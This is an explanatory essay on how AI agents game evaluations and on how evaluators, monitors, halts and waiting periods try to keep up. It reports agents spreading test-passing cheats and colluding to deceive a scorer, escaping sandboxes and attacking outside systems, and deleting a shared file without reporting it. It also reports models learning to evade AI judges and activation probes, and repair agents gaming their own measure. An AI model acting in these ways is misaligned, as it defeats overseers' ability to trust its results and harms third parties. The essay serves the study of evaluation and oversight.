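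Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating also began without an example, since a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after he removed it.

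Evaluators want to stop cheats from spreading by rejecting the ones they catch. The table gives results from several of the experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
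| An accepted cheat | 94–96% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat in the record both because it seems to be permitted and because it shows them a method. Agents copied cheats labelled "accepted" more often, which supports the first explanation. They also often copied cheats labelled "rejected", which supports the second, because no honest program could pass and the cheat showed them one that did. So rejecting a cheat is not enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing cheats from the record would stop the spread.

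A warning worked much better before the check had accepted the cheat. This is similar to Kane's point that regulators find it hard to abolish a popular exploit. In another experiment, where the record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, two did.

In these teams, an agent could learn an exploit by reading one file. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and the submissions were unlabelled. With one planted cheater in each network, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12 per cent.

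The habit was easier to remove than one that training has built into a model's weights. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new agent therefore works rather like going back to a checkpoint, if the notes and shared files are clean.

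The 94 per cent is close to a worst case, because these problems offered no honest way to pass. Wu and Tang's training experiments showed earlier that models turn to exploits sooner when honest rewards are scarce. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance is not a fixed trait of one company's models.

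Agents have also shared exploits outside such studies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the exercise also escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

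### How much the rate varies

Other tests show that frequent cheating is not inevitable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

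| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its distance from the OpenAI models could be partly due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20 per cent, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5. Developers can evidently reduce cheating from one version to the next, although the tracker doesn't show how they did it or what trade-offs it involved.

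A low cheating rate here would not guarantee good behaviour in a team. Vaid's main model cheated in only 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. The measured rate also depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to count cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that strict warnings reduced the cheating rate of 22 models on a set of security exercises from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though some of the remaining cheating shifted to other methods. The models adapted without retraining, and the evaluator had to check for those other methods.

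### Public tests that wear out

Companies, researchers and governments compare models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems with a score. A benchmark stops being useful when the best models all score near its maximum. This can happen because everyone has improved or because everyone has learned the same tricks for scoring well, as Meyer and Gupta pointed out about performance measures in general.

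SWE-bench Verified is largely a case of the second kind. A model has to repair 500 real faults in public software projects, and hidden tests check each repair. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts had checked it. The company stopped using it 18 months later and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. If all the flawed problems were impossible, a perfect and honest programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had reached 80.9 per cent.

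Some models had also been trained on the answers, because the bugs and their fixes were on public websites and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a new option from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that option, but the task did not mention it.

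This kind of *contamination* raises a score without anyone trying to cheat. It can also happen during the test, when an agent uses information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. NIST counts this as contamination and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. For the published repairs, D may have been close to zero, because many of the answers were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI says the benchmark still gave a strong signal at first, so the damage probably grew as models memorized more of the answers.

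FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, became useless because scores came close to the maximum. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, keeps the problems private. The best score at its announcement in July 2025 was 6.25 per cent, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

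OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, and that Epoch withheld the other 20. A model that had only memorised those 28 could not have scored above 58 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. The difference may be chance, but memorisation would have favoured the problems OpenAI had. This is good evidence that the models had learned to do the mathematics.

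The same model can master one test and have partly memorized another. OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39 per cent on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may be harder in other ways, so memorization may not explain the whole difference. Koretz and colleagues used a similar method in 1990, when they asked pupils about the same mathematics in unfamiliar ways.

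Differences in scores sometimes come from test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

### Can new tests arrive in time?

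When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder set called SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation within ten months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. If so, the top-scoring model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

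| Benchmark | Useful life | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Flawed tests and contamination |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About eight months of rising scores | Flawed tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | Models solved nearly all of it |

For the two coding benchmarks, these lifespans also give a rough estimate of L, because many of the flaws were present from the start. OpenAI had needed several rounds of expert review to find them. For SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents did much of the checking, and the company says such flaws are easier to find than they were even a short time ago. Even so, the agents and their supervisor judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers put the number at 249.

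The time needed to build a replacement is harder to establish. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and OpenAI's cleaned-up version in August 2024, so that repair took between about eight months and a year and a half. It required three experts to review each of 1,699 problems. Building a benchmark may therefore take about as long as the benchmark then remains useful.

Evaluators can still keep up by working on several benchmarks at once. If a benchmark takes 12 months to build and lasts eight, they need to have one or two in preparation at all times. If it lasts only two months, they need six. The work therefore increases as models improve and benchmarks become outdated sooner, even if nobody games them. A replacement also has to be sound, and SWE-Bench Pro shows that a harder test can have the same faults as the one before it.

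Keeping a benchmark private can make it last longer. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately, and Gray Swan hides the contents of its tests to keep them out of training data. But outsiders can't check private questions, which was also Phelps's complaint about the secret school tests of 1990. It took an audit of the actual problems to reveal that SWE-bench Verified was rejecting correct answers. Only the owner of a private benchmark can carry out such an audit, and Gray Swan also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that an owner may find and publish its own mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch reported that faults in two of the problems had affected earlier scores.

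## Can evaluators be made faster, or optimizers slower?

An evaluator that cannot keep up with an optimizer can try to shorten L by noticing and repairing exploits sooner, or to lengthen D by making exploits harder to find. If neither works well enough, it can still limit the harm exploits do before they are repaired.

### Monitors that take part in training

The ratchet effect does little to hinder frequent revision during training. A developer could therefore check every rollout as it happens and penalise each exploit immediately, which would bring L close to zero.

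Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter model that could overwrite the tests for its programs. They ran each set-up ten times. One monitor was a larger AI model that read each program and judged whether it cheated, though its instructions did not mention overwriting tests. Another was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. The probe had been trained on other kinds of data. With either monitor in place, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

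The model also learned to evade the monitors. The judge tended to accept explanations, and the model supplied them. A block of explanation followed the code in 5 per cent of hacks without a monitor and 29 per cent with the judge. The share of hacks that printed neatly labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. With the probe, the model first made more use of hacks that the probe had never detected. Later, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score.

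Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases. These did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can't exploit random errors, because no way of writing a hack makes an error more likely. With the monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, an attempt to hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so training favoured honest work. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern that a model can find during training, so the monitor, like any other measure, has its own discovery time.

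Adding more AI judges may help less than hoped, because a panel of them could agree on a wrong verdict. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. When Wong and colleagues showed the same hacks to three other judges that the model had never trained against, those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 per cent. More capable judges held up better. A model trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of new problems honestly, compared with 12.7 per cent under the weaker Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had been about equally accurate before training.

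Light penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. Heavy ones suppressed it more often but strengthened the model's incentive to evade the monitor, and at the heaviest setting the model gave almost nothing but wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs. A developer can instead exclude the attempts that a monitor flags from training. With the probe, this prevented the shift in internal activity, but hacks that the probe didn't detect still spread. A model may also learn to produce attempts that will be excluded when it is likely to fail a task, as Cursor's did with invalid tool calls.

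Better design made a large difference on two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In the other, it wrote short biographies and invented facts to look thorough. Wong and colleagues switched to a more capable judge, had it flag more cases, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. The model then flattered patients no more than a model trained without the loophole did. The improved judge also fully suppressed the invented facts, while the first judge had had no effect on them. But the researchers had chosen these loopholes and could measure them exactly, and they warn that monitoring can't replace designing the environments carefully.

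A monitor can also examine a run afterwards to estimate when the hacking began, which tells the developer how far to roll back. Wang and colleagues tested monitors that read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and dated the onset to the earliest suspicious step that later ones supported. This requires reading only 48 answers, but in a run of 480 steps the sampled steps would be about 30 apart, and the share of stories containing Prime Intellect's planted words rose from almost nothing to half in about 20 steps.

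Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the newest models solve more hard problems without writing down any reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also evaded a monitor more often when it saw only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. If so, noticing an exploit could take longer, even though each check takes only seconds.

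### Agents that make the repairs

Fixing a flaw can be harder than finding it. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubts that AI systems will patch software flaws as easily as they find them, because a patch often requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Large organisations already delay updates for fear of breaking something. He suggests that AI could speed up patching by testing each patch on a simulated copy of the system.

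Flaws in rewards are also easier to find than to fix. Finding an exploit takes only one case where the score is high and the work is bad, while a repair has to keep every other score sensible. An obvious fix can make hacking worse, as Prime Intellect's ban on words containing "v" did.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that repair faults in a model's behaviour. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, one at a time. For each, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model, tested it, and tried again. Anthropic measured success as the share of the "safety gap" an agent closed. A method that raises a model's test score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75 per cent of the gap.

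The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception they closed 85 per cent on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent. The researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after a test, whereas in one run an agent submitted more than 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of quick repetition than of who has better ideas.

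Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best solution needed only about 2,000 training examples.

The agents' 60 hours is far less than the month Anthropic spent repairing its environments in April, but the agents changed how a model behaves and left the rewards alone. A model that goes back to a faulty environment might learn the exploit again, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 60 hours also began after someone had named the failures and built tests for them. The company notes that some failures may be so rare or so new that no test exists.

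Some of the agents tried to game the measure they were meant to raise. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic had already learned that Claude could fetch the answers to a test from a remote server or report only its best results. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning. The UK institute, however, expects such reasoning to become less informative.

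People could spend less time repairing and more time checking. But human decisions were already the bottleneck in Anthropic's spring backlog, so faster repair agents won't shorten it unless developers also let machines decide some cases. Developers could reasonably start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as removing a suspicious environment from training for a day, and let people decide whether to put it back.

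### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have often noticed gaming before the institution did, as Koretz and colleagues did in the school district. Outsiders normally see an AI model only after the developer has finished it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the group has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

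OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

In principle, embedded evaluators shorten L because they can see a fault while the model is still in training and have less reason than employees to dismiss it.

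So far there is little evidence of faster repairs. METR's first published assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addressed a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

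*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before METR's staff moved in, argues that METR is not, because it has too few people, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

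METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it will publish things a company dislikes. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic and its critics both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. A law could give evaluators the same security, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed one. Legal powers may not be enough, though, since the regulators in Kane's history of banking had them in full and still acted years too late.

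### Making exploits harder to find

Hiding a measure can discourage a worker from experimenting, much as random replacement does in Li and colleagues' model. But hiding the measure does little against a training algorithm that receives the score, as Prime Intellect's secret reward for "copper" showed.

A hidden measure can still work if it never affects training, like the tests that Anthropic withheld from its repair agents. The developer also has to avoid using it to choose between models. Suppose 50 versions of a model are equally good and their scores on a hidden test vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer will on average score about 4.5 points above the typical version. A developer who releases that version for its score has started to optimize the hidden test, and will overestimate the model.

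Developers can also look for exploits before the real run. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic asked its outside testers to have each model try to escape from its sandbox before any security test. This should happen under close supervision, with no internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it gets out. Testers should also check that each task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it, as Vaid's agents did. Testing the sandbox this way resembles Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox. It leaves later models with only the exploits that the tested model failed to find.

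Some training recipes delay exploits without removing them, as the task orders chosen with SimHack did. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems have a similar effect. At the start, their model could solve 20 per cent of the problems in the hard set and 49 per cent of those in the easy set. Without a monitor, it learned to hack in every run on the hard set. On the easy set, it learned to hack in 60 per cent of runs, about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so some of those runs seem to have avoided the exploit altogether.

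At the pace that Deng and colleagues recorded for a model of this size, 70 steps take about four and a half hours. That is too short to help an institution that meets once a month, but an automatic monitor could use that time. The drawback of easy problems is that models learn less from them, which is why developers choose hard ones. In this experiment the easy set did not have this drawback, and models that hacked after training on it did slightly better on new problems. But a developer whose model already solves most of its problems, as Cursor's did, can't go back to easy ones for long.

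### Stopping before the proxy fails

A developer can also stop optimizing while the proxy is still a good guide. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) shows when to stop if the developer knows roughly how far the proxy can differ from the goal.

Each possible way a system can behave can be described as a point in space, whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the goal each have a direction in which their value rises fastest. If the angle between the two directions is small, moving towards one usually means moving towards the other. Training moves in the direction of the proxy until it reaches the edge of what is possible. It then has to turn and follow the edge, gaining less of the proxy for each unit of movement, and some of these turns lead away from the goal.

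The developer doesn't know the goal's exact direction, only that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. A move is certain to improve the goal as long as

angle between the move and the proxy < 90° − θ

Suppose θ is 30 degrees. Training first moves 10 units straight towards the proxy, then 10 units at 50 degrees to it, then 10 units at 70 degrees. The limit is 60 degrees, so the rule stops training before the last stretch. The table shows what each stretch adds. In the last two columns, the goal lies 30 degrees from the proxy, on a different side in each.

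| Stretch | Gain in the proxy | Gain in the goal, worst case | Gain in the goal, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the proxy | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| At 50 degrees | 6.4 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| At 70 degrees | 3.4 | −1.7 | 7.7 |

In the worst case, the rule prevents a loss that the developer couldn't have seen, since the proxy was still rising. In the best case, it gives up 7.7 of a possible 25.7 units (30 per cent). Even if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping would have given up 17 per cent of the available gain. A developer who follows the rule accepts smaller gains whenever the proxy is good in order to be safe when it is bad.

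The rule sets a stopping point, and a faster optimizer just reaches it sooner, so the evaluator doesn't have to keep up with the optimizer. The difficulty is choosing the angle to allow for. A more cautious developer who allowed for 60 degrees would have to stop after the first stretch and lose about half the gain if the proxy was right. One who assumed 10 degrees would continue into the last stretch and do harm if the true angle was 30. To know the largest possible angle, a developer needs to know how badly the reward could be wrong, including in ways that nobody has thought of. The proof also concerns worlds with a limited number of situations and actions, and Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated ones. Nobody knows how to calculate the angle for a large language model.

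### Automatic halts

Financial markets have had to limit the damage from machines that act faster than people can respond. On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

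The trouble involved a program that used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. A large investor was using it to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. But high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, so volume rose while real demand fell, and the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

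At 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling for several minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those shortly before. Rules for a market-wide halt had existed since the 1980s, but they required a 10 per cent fall and were not triggered.

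In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute pause in trading of any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 a stricter system replaced this rule. It blocks trades beyond a set distance from a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The first threshold for a market-wide halt fell from 10 to 7 per cent.

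The pause worked in five seconds, but people needed almost five months to understand the crash and publish the official report. Evaluators need to act at machine speed only to stop an exploit, not to repair the flaw behind it.

The same separation helps in a training run. Suppose an exploit becomes common every 20 hours, a monitor takes one hour to detect it, and a person takes nine hours to fix it. If training continues in the meantime, the model games its reward for 10 hours out of every 30. If the monitor halts the run, the model games its reward for one hour out of 30 and the computers stand idle for nine. The slow fix still costs time and money, but the model doesn't train on the exploit while the person works.

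Anthropic built a halt of this kind after the summer's incidents. A classifier checks whether a model is trying to escape from its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluations, after they had finished. In its riskier training environments, Anthropic uses a modified version designed to keep the model from learning to evade it.

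A halt needs a trigger that a machine can recognise. A sudden drop in prices or an unexpected internet connection is easy to detect, but OpenAI's goblins would not have triggered a halt. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new rules for US shares produced nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many were in funds whose value depends on other shares, and the pauses made those funds harder to price. A developer whose monitor raises many false alarms will face pressure to loosen it, much as Anthropic's reviewers came to dismiss correct flags.

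### Waiting periods

A waiting period can catch faults that no monitor recognises, because everyone stops for a fixed time whether or not anyone has seen a problem.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and wider control over the pace of development.

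Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed *pretraining* its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

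A wait doesn't change D or L in the revision cycle, but it keeps a fault from passing into the next generation while people look for it. How much this helps depends on the fault. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, so a 14-day wait might have been enough. Anthropic's April overhaul took about a month, which would fit within a 60-day wait. The leaked chain of thought went unnoticed in at least three models, and a wait would have helped only if someone had used the time to check.

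Forecasters have estimated how much these steps would postpone very powerful AI. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining, during which Anthropic's other research continues, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The table gives the estimates.

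| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The effects are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei wrote in September about gaining an extra year or two, and these proposals would not provide that much time.

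Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar result by multiplication. If six more generations of models separate us from losing control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei rejects such proposals. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

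The estimates are a strong objection to the idea that a short wait provides enough time to solve alignment, but a weaker objection to using the wait for inspection. An evaluator given 60 days to examine each new model has the full 60 days even if superintelligence arrives only four months later than it otherwise would have. For inspection, 60 days must be longer than the time needed to find and repair the model's faults, and the forecasters' calculations don't address whether it is.

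David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, opposes the plan for a different reason. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can absorb the fixed cost of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies that adapt many small models for business customers can't. VandeHei and Allen respond that safety advocates also worry about small models, since users can download and alter them until few safeguards remain.

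Sacks's argument is strongest against the audits and embedded evaluators, because their cost isn't much lower for a small company. It is weaker against the waiting period, which as Amodei describes it would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater abilities, and few small companies train those. Most of the burden would fall on a large developer, which would have to leave its best model out of its own research for two or three months while a competitor outside the law's reach would not.
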